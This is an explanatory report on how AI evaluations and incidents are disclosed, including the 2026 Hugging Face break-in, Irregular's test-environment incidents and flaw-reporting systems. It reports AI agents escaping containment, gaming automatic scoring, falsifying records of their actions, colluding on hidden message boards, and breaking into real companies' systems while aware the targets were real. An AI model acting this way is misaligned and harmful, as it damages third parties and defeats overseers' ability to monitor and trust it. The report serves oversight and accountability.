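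METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on the four companies seems to have appeared by early December. Since the first exercise, METR has worked with companies separately. In October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Its November assessment of AI-driven research covers only Anthropic. Such work can examine one company in more depth, but it doesn't show readers how several companies looked over the same period.

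### How to read a redaction summary statement

METR began the Frontier Risk Report with a redaction summary, in which it said that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

The tester has seen the missing material and can at least vouch that it wouldn't have changed the result. METR (2025) did something similar for a risk report that Anthropic had written itself. It read the full and redacted versions and found the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified.

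But the statement covers only the tester's own conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, those conclusions concerned rogue deployments. A company could have removed a fact that was very important to another question, such as how it compared with its competitors, and METR's statement would still have been correct. Readers also have to trust the tester's judgment of what is important. METR's admission about its working relationships is relevant here because the same people decided which redactions to contest and which to flag.

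A statement in which the tester warns that redactions mattered can be more informative than an unqualified one. METR attached such a warning to its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers had to take them largely on trust.

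METR's agreement for that assessment gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Testers should have at least that right, because otherwise a company could also redact any mention of the redactions. But when a company can veto a report, as Anthropic could with the October review, the public sees these disclosures only if the company allows the report to be published.

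Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a company could block the findings, but the tester would still disclose the purpose and dates of its work. Readers would then know that a test's results were missing and might suspect the worst, perhaps unfairly. That suspicion would give the company a reason to publish. Charnock and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that companies can't block findings at all. They point out that even in METR and Redwood's investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

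### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has tried to set minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in a standard called AEF-1, which covers independence, access and transparency (METR, 2025). SecureBio, a Forum member, and METR staff contributed to the standard.

In Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, testers must at least be able to send the model any requests they choose, and ideally can examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results, and be open about how they reached them.

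SecureBio explains how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to assess something important, it says so in its public report. It never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it discloses other conflicts of interest.

Before publishing, SecureBio lets the developer identify confidential business information for redaction. The developer may not remove results just because they are unfavorable, and SecureBio discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. SecureBio also withholds information that could help someone cause biological harm, whatever the developer wants. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

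These rules are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, under which testers need OpenAI's approval to publish and OpenAI can refuse for any reason. Yet SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. It may have negotiated better terms or be relying on OpenAI not to use its full powers. Outsiders can't easily find out which, because OpenAI has treated the terms of such agreements as confidential.

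The forum has also set conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. According to Charnock and colleagues, these evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the company or rewards that depend on what they find.

A tester can adopt AEF-1 on its own, but it still needs the developer to grant it access. Adan and colleagues argue that the standard assumes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing. They describe a project by Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, which translated two benchmarks into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The team published independently, but it relied on free credits from OpenAI, several co-authors worked at OpenAI, and the companies could have cut off its access at any time.

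### Government institutes

Government testers have more standing than a nonprofit, but they also usually need a company's agreement to test an unreleased model. UK AISI sees its independence and freedom from conflicts of interest as reasons to trust its tests. It also considers the science too young for outside tests to certify that a model is safe, so its silence about a model doesn't imply approval.

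The institute has sometimes published results without naming the models. Its first results, in May 2024, referred to them by color. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two unnamed models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours in the second. Policymakers can see from this that safeguards are improving, but customers can't tell which model to avoid.

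AISI named GPT-5.5 and Astra when it published its findings on them. Both AISI and OpenAI disclosed the institute's cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI described the method only in general terms. That seems sensible, because readers can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how to defeat it. In a discussion of evaluation practice that UK AISI summarized, participants agreed that openness about methods can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they did not settle what evaluators should share.

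AI safety institutes can name models more freely when they don't need anyone's permission. Their international network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first two, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, all of which outsiders can download and run.

Even there, the members didn't have equal control. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. For the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff received credit as co-authors. But the published records don't show that it ran any models. An institute in that position can publish its part of the analysis but may not be able to check the results or repeat the test later.

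The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published less about the American models it tests by agreement. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it issued joint reports with AISI on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. In 2025, under its new name, it published detailed evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it could download without an agreement.

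American companies themselves disclosed at least some of what CAISI found in their products. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI would have had much less reason to announce a flaw that it couldn't fix.

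## How were the model break-ins during security tests in 2026 disclosed?

In spring and summer 2026, AI models broke into real companies' computer systems during security tests that should have stayed inside closed environments. OpenAI ran one of these tests itself in July, and its models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in outsiders only afterwards, to investigate. The other break-ins happened during tests run by Irregular, an invited tester, and involved models from four developers.

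### Six weeks of announcements about Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the first to disclose a break-in, on July 16, four days before OpenAI told it where the attack had come from. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on July 17 to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own models, and it published its first notice on July 21.

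The next major disclosure came on August 5, when OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been communicating through improvised message boards since May. They said the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, where the activity continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face had published a technical account of its side a week earlier. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page one.

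OpenAI had moved quickly once it knew its models were responsible, but its report shows it could have known much sooner. OpenAI wrote that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

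OpenAI followed responsible disclosure for the software flaw within a day. It seems to have had no comparable routine for the models' behavior. OpenAI said its incident response leaders didn't realize that the agents' communication was significant, and conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and all the messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. Forlini also noted that the report was nearly all prose, whereas Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what he already knew and had reflected very little on its decisions and safety culture.

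### The terms of the outside investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work at its offices that evening. They planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and again on August 15, for a total of six days.

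OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the material they read dated from July 7 or later, so they saw very little of the weeks in which OpenAI had missed its warnings. The break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13 was also out of scope.

The agreement covered seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
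- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behavior?

The first six were close to questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about investigating such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the behavior belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. These are serious gaps in judging whether something similar could happen again.

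OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. It also limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, citing intellectual property. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked where they had done so. The limit matters because much of the report is about motives, which readers can judge better from a model's exact words. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. In their redaction summary statement, the investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

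Under METR's usual policy, the investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had six days, far too little time to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned that relying on AI could weaken their work.

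Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It once failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

The investigators also couldn't run the model used by about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model, an internal research prototype, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the agents had done but couldn't test what they would do with a different task or different instructions.

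### What the outside report added

OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from the first signs in May to the response in July, while the outside report covers the attack in much more depth. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,200 agents on the main message board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from each other, but about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

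According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that their cheating would pass as legitimate work. Press accounts had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, and OpenAI's report describes agents searching for solutions and other material relevant to their tasks. But the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The agents were wrong about the scoring, and OpenAI hadn't switched on the check they were trying to fool.

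The investigators concluded from the models' reasoning that agents had recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but had joined in anyway. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon took part.

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% falsified some entries, though the falsifications the investigators found were only small, obvious tests. These were aimed at fooling the automatic scoring, not human readers. The investigators looked for more extensive tampering and found none, but the records were their main evidence, and they acknowledged that sufficiently skillful tampering might leave no trace.

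They found that the test had probably contributed to the agents' behavior, a possibility OpenAI itself had raised. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into by the intended route, and agents with an impossible task looked widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI similarly reported that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. A flawed test helps explain why the agents started cheating, but it's a much weaker explanation for why hundreds of them went on to attack another company.

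### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics argued that the investigation wasn't independent in any ordinary sense, because OpenAI's right to redact gave it broad editorial control and the investigators knew that OpenAI could refuse to invite them next time. Others objected that three people with seven questions were far too few for an incident of this size. Critics also complained that OpenAI could take credit for an independent investigation without having faced one. One critic wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that US transport investigators have after a crash.

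The investigators emphasized that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had given them more data when they asked. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. It also raised the limit on how fast they could process text to ten times the original rate.

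To check OpenAI's claim that the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, although some of the transcripts had gaps.

The extra visits improved the report. The investigators at first thought that a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. They didn't learn until the third visit that it usually referred to one agent, which had assigned work to many of the others. If they had stopped after the two planned days, they would have misunderstood how the agents organized themselves.

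In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this had affected judgment calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions."

This reply answers the complaint about thin evidence better than the one about control. OpenAI gave the investigators more data but didn't let them answer more questions, and each return visit required a separate decision. OpenAI seems unlikely to have used redaction to protect its image on the questions the report covered, since the published findings are already embarrassing. The investigation's limited scope probably mattered more than redaction, because the investigators never got to examine OpenAI's failed safeguards or the later break-in to its own systems, so there was nothing about them to redact.

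### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The investigators relied on OpenAI's staff as well as its data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who helped them understand the agents' behavior and explained how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. On October 1, five weeks after the two reports came out, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety.

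Two of the three safety team members OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information by not following its procedures.

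The three replied on October 8 in a four-page letter. They denied leaking concerns to the news site *The Information* about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, the subject of an article the site had published in September. They also denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR. They worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

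Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was being fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

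OpenAI responded the next day that it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specific reasons or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

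Outsiders can't settle this. Only Korbak's account ties a dismissal directly to METR, and it rests on a conversation that OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed. Wang's case, as she describes it, involves a quite different allegation. A company can have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and Korbak may have shared something he shouldn't have. But because OpenAI hasn't explained what he did wrong, the next employee who helps an outside investigator won't know what they're allowed to share, and will probably share less.

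The dispute was still unresolved two weeks later. On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described it as a disagreement over how staff may work with outside evaluators. METR did publish its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that month, though METR's researcher may have finished the work before the dismissals.

### Irregular's tests and four developers

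Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's systems and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the test environment connected. Some of the models found real systems and broke into them.

Nobody seems to have noticed the break-ins until OpenAI published its first notice about Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs for similar behavior. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started searching on July 23, found three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a case involving OpenAI's models.

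Irregular later said that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, as Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported. In Anthropic's case, the warning had gone the other way. The developers then made their announcements over seven weeks:

| Date of announcement | Developer | How it learned | What it announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | From its own review on July 23–24 | Three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, starting in April |
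| August 4 | OpenAI | From Irregular on July 29 | A model had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target |
| August 5 | Meta | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | A model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service, and Meta was investigating |
| September 18 | Google | From Irregular in late July, by Irregular's account | Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May |

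Google confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. If Google told those companies promptly, the people most at risk didn't have to learn of the incidents from the press. But everyone else, including other companies that used Irregular, had to judge the problem without knowing about Google's part in it.

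### How one fault looked like several

From the start, reporters and commentators counted companies' announcements rather than individual break-ins. When Anthropic published its notice, Willison (2026) linked it to the Hugging Face attack and wrote that this was turning into "something of a pattern." Nolan (2026), in *Fortune*, called Anthropic the second major AI lab that month to disclose real-world hacks by its models. After Meta's statement, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta's case as the third in recent weeks, although Anthropic alone had already disclosed three break-ins.

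The Hugging Face attack could fairly be described as a company losing control of its models, because the models found their own way out of a closed environment. That description fits Irregular's tests less well, because the way out was already open. Readers who followed these stories could easily have missed this difference and concluded that one company after another was losing control of its models.

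The developers published some clues to the common cause. Anthropic named Irregular in July. Near the end of *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) mentioned that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other labs in the same test environment. But the notice covered AISI's July incident too, a separate case in which AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet. Two of the 19 events in that incident involved an OpenAI model. Meta blamed Irregular's set-up and called its case similar to earlier ones, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

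On August 7, Irregular said in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue." It wouldn't say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said that by then it had told every affected developer, which would include Google. On August 26, Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) still referred only to models from "at least three firms."

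Probably only Irregular could have given a full account in early August. It may have had to stay silent, since an invited tester usually owes each client confidentiality. But four such duties together can leave the public with a misleading account, even if each is reasonable. Irregular could have disclosed how many clients were affected without naming them, if its contracts allowed it.

After Google's confirmation, Constantin (2026) argued in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the incidents now pointed to a problem with managing a supplier, whose test environment was misconfigured, rather than with what the four labs' models can do. This was a useful correction, but the shared fault explains only how the models got online, not what they did next.

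Anthropic's three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, and Sabin reported that Google's model stopped too. Anthropic cautioned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Still, the incidents suggest that better containment at Irregular would have solved only part of the problem.

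The developers also described the fault differently. Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. If so, Meta probably put too much of the blame on Irregular.

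### What the models damaged

The break-ins were not harmless, even though the connection was accidental. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the model took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins.

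Less is publicly known about the other developers' cases. In OpenAI's case, Irregular found no effects beyond the affected website's own data, but its audit was unfinished when OpenAI published this finding. Reuters cited a report by *The Information* that Meta's model had altered the internal environment of the company it broke into. Irregular's spokesperson stressed that none of the incidents involved "a sophisticated cyber action." Martin pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which one of its models had gone. Even if the methods were simple, that is hardly reassuring, because it suggests that a model can do real damage without unusual skill.

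The separate announcements also make it hard to work out the total damage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a case where a fictional target shared its name with a real organization or website. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the real ones, so readers can't tell whether models from different developers broke into the same one. Irregular promised a white paper on good practice for running such tests, not on what had happened in its own tests. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an outside review of its incidents. METR would have all the transcripts and could run the models involved, which OpenAI hadn't allowed for the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

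## How do uninvited researchers report flaws?

Irregular knew which developers to tell about the fault in its test environment because it was working for them. Uninvited researchers often have no contacts at any developer, so they have to work out whom to tell, what to send, how long to wait and what to publish. Suppose someone testing a public chatbot at home finds a jailbreak that also works on chatbots from two other companies.

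### Finding the right inbox

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know these systems existed or couldn't tell which one to use for a particular flaw.

The systems also accept different kinds of reports. Google sorts prompt-based attacks into four categories, but its vulnerability program takes only three of them and sends reports about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI has more than one channel for some of the same problems. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, which matters to someone who may have broken a company's terms of service to find the flaw.

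A researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models would probably have to report it to each company, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53. People are more likely to complete a short form, but it may not give the company enough information to reproduce the problem. Most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. That often provides too little detail, because a name like Claude covers several versions and modes, some of them inside other companies' products.

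Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), many people instead either email the developer and see nothing come of it, or post the flaw on social media to shame the company. Longpre objects that neither approach ensures a fix.

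### Deadlines, and why they fit AI badly

In software security, responsible disclosure usually sets a deadline, after which the researcher publishes the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies 90 days. The deadline is meant to stop companies from putting off repairs forever, and publication lets users protect themselves.

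This works best when the researcher knows who is affected and the company can fix the flaw completely. Neither is certain with the jailbreak. If one of the three companies blocks it within a week, publishing then would put the other two companies' users at risk, but waiting for the slowest company would leave everyone uninformed. Other firms may have built products on the same models without telling the public, so the researcher can't warn them.

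The lack of a complete fix is a harder problem. If a company can only make the jailbreak less likely to work, there is no clear moment when publication becomes safe. The company could keep asking for more time in good faith, and the jailbreak could still work on day 90.

Company rules don't always help researchers report flaws. Derek Johnson reports in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that Anthropic's disclosure policy bars researchers from revealing a vulnerability to the public or any third party without "notice" from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing." That is reasonable for an ordinary software bug in Anthropic's own systems. But if the policy covers the jailbreak, then taken literally, it would stop the researcher from warning the other two companies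 until Anthropic agreed.

### What the researcher risks

Uninvited researchers who find a flaw may have broken the company's rules by testing the model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) explains that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, including attempts to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for national security threats. Companies could suspend the researcher's account, and some had suspended people who reported flaws. A lawsuit would be worse, but a ban is probably the more immediate worry, since it could end a project that depends on one company's model.

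The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. A company might argue that someone who broke its terms had no authorization. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would no longer charge people under this law for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." Someone checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, for instance, isn't obviously looking for a security flaw. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

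Copyright law creates another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, which can include software, and a company might claim that getting around a model's filters violates this ban. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, write that HackerOne has supported an exemption for good-faith AI research and urged the Justice Department to extend its policy. A company might not win in court, but a researcher working alone may not want to risk a lawsuit.

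### Safe harbor, from 2024 to now

In July 2023, many of the leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The following March, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbor. The letter's organizers had reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. They wanted AI safety researchers to have the kind of protection that Congress already encouraged for security researchers.

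Companies have reason to hesitate before promising not to take legal action against researchers. A researcher checking whether a model gives weapons advice looks much like someone who wants the advice, and an attacker could claim to be doing research. Longpre and Appel would therefore limit the promise to cases where the company has no evidence that the researcher broke its published rules. This seems fair, though an automated system could still ban the researcher before anyone at the company reviews the case.

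HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorized, promises not to sue, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also supports researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. In its documentation, HackerOne adds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and can't withdraw the protection afterwards.

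These are strong terms, but companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary software is on by default for new programs. The AI version also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so the researcher with the jailbreak would need all three companies to have adopted it. HackerOne's announcement didn't name any companies that had adopted it.

OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report security flaws and rewards some of them through its bug bounty. It also selects outside red-teamers through applications to join a network and assigns them to projects. CyberScoop found that some of them might work as little as five to ten hours a year.

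### A standard report and a place to send it

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors from 24 organizations proposed a more complete system. It starts with a standard flaw report, modeled on those in software security, that any company could use. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the report includes:

- the system tested, with timestamps
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
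- how often the bad output appears, if the flaw is in the model's answers
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is

Some fields are optional, and the form fills in others automatically. Reporting how often the jailbreak worked is particularly useful. If it worked in, say, 14 of 50 tries, the company can tell that it isn't a rare lapse and can repeat the test after changing its safeguards.

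The requirement to name a policy is more awkward, because a model can cause harm in ways its developer never thought to forbid. Longpre and colleagues later defined flaws to include violations of implicit policies. This definition covers more harms but also gives a company more room to argue that its model is working as intended.

Researchers would follow rules of engagement borrowed from well-meaning hackers, such as not harming users, protecting people's privacy and reporting responsibly. In return, companies would protect them from lawsuits and punitive account bans. Each company would also replace its general email address with a reporting channel where people could submit flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed them.

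The proposal also includes flaw bounties, which would pay for reports of security bugs and other problems, such as a model giving biased medical advice. But a bounty with confidentiality terms like those OpenAI set for GPT-5 would bring the company more reports without making any of them public.

The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to data providers and app makers as well as developers. For sensitive flaws, the center would set how long to wait before telling the public and handle requests for more time, so a researcher who found a jailbreak wouldn't have to decide alone whether to give the slowest company an extension.

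Stanford HAI also describes the center as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and what developers are doing about them. This could put some pressure on slow companies, though the center would have no power to force fixes. It would add some risk, since each extra recipient of a working attack could leak it.

### What exists so far

On July 1, 2026, several of the same researchers released a demo of FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the system stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

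Otherwise, the person has to complete only six fields, but can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. Longpre and colleagues chose this compromise after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found that people who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more information. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and produces a file that the recipients' software can read.

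By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, so attackers have no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal. But the people running it also can't see which flaws are still open or whether a company has ignored one for months. The proposed center could have tracked both.

The CERT Coordination Center, which manages the disclosure of software flaws that affect several companies, could do part of this job. Lauren McIlvenny explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that FLARE-AI connects to the center's existing platform. The center's staff can review a report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, and give the flaw a CVE ID, a public reference number that software security teams already use.

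At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers had tested early versions using real flaws they had previously found, which helped the team fix confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues left it to future work to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Congress has also considered a national program. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarizes a bill that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up voluntary flaw reporting and would support a national database. Such a database would be closer to the 2025 proposal than FLARE-AI is, but companies could still decline to take part.

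### Transluce's answer on what to publish

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026, as the AEF-1 standard requires of evaluators. The policy treats security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws differently.

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, gives malicious actors meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and has a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. Transluce generally tells the developer about such vulnerabilities first. If the system is already public, it usually publishes within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. When a vulnerability may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them.

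Transluce mostly studies behavioral flaws, such as deception, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on whether a fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, reporting that a chatbot flatters its users helps people choose another product and gives attackers almost no help.

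Universal jailbreaks don't fit this division neatly. Transluce counts them as security vulnerabilities because they are so severe, but they often lack the specific fix that its definition requires. Warning the developer still seems right, since a partial fix is better than none. But under this policy, the researcher's jailbreak could still work on day 60.

Transluce may make an exception and withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers can't reliably patch afterwards.

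Transluce may also skip the advance warning for companies that have retaliated against researchers or that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives companies a modest incentive to adopt such a policy. But when Transluce signs a non-disclosure agreement to get special access, that agreement can override Transluce's whole disclosure policy.

### Helping attackers or helping others check

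If researchers publish only that they broke a model, readers can't tell whether the attack was serious, how often it worked or whether the test was sound. A security company might exaggerate the result to win customers, and a developer might play it down to keep its own. Publishing the full method would let others check the result, but it would also give attackers instructions.

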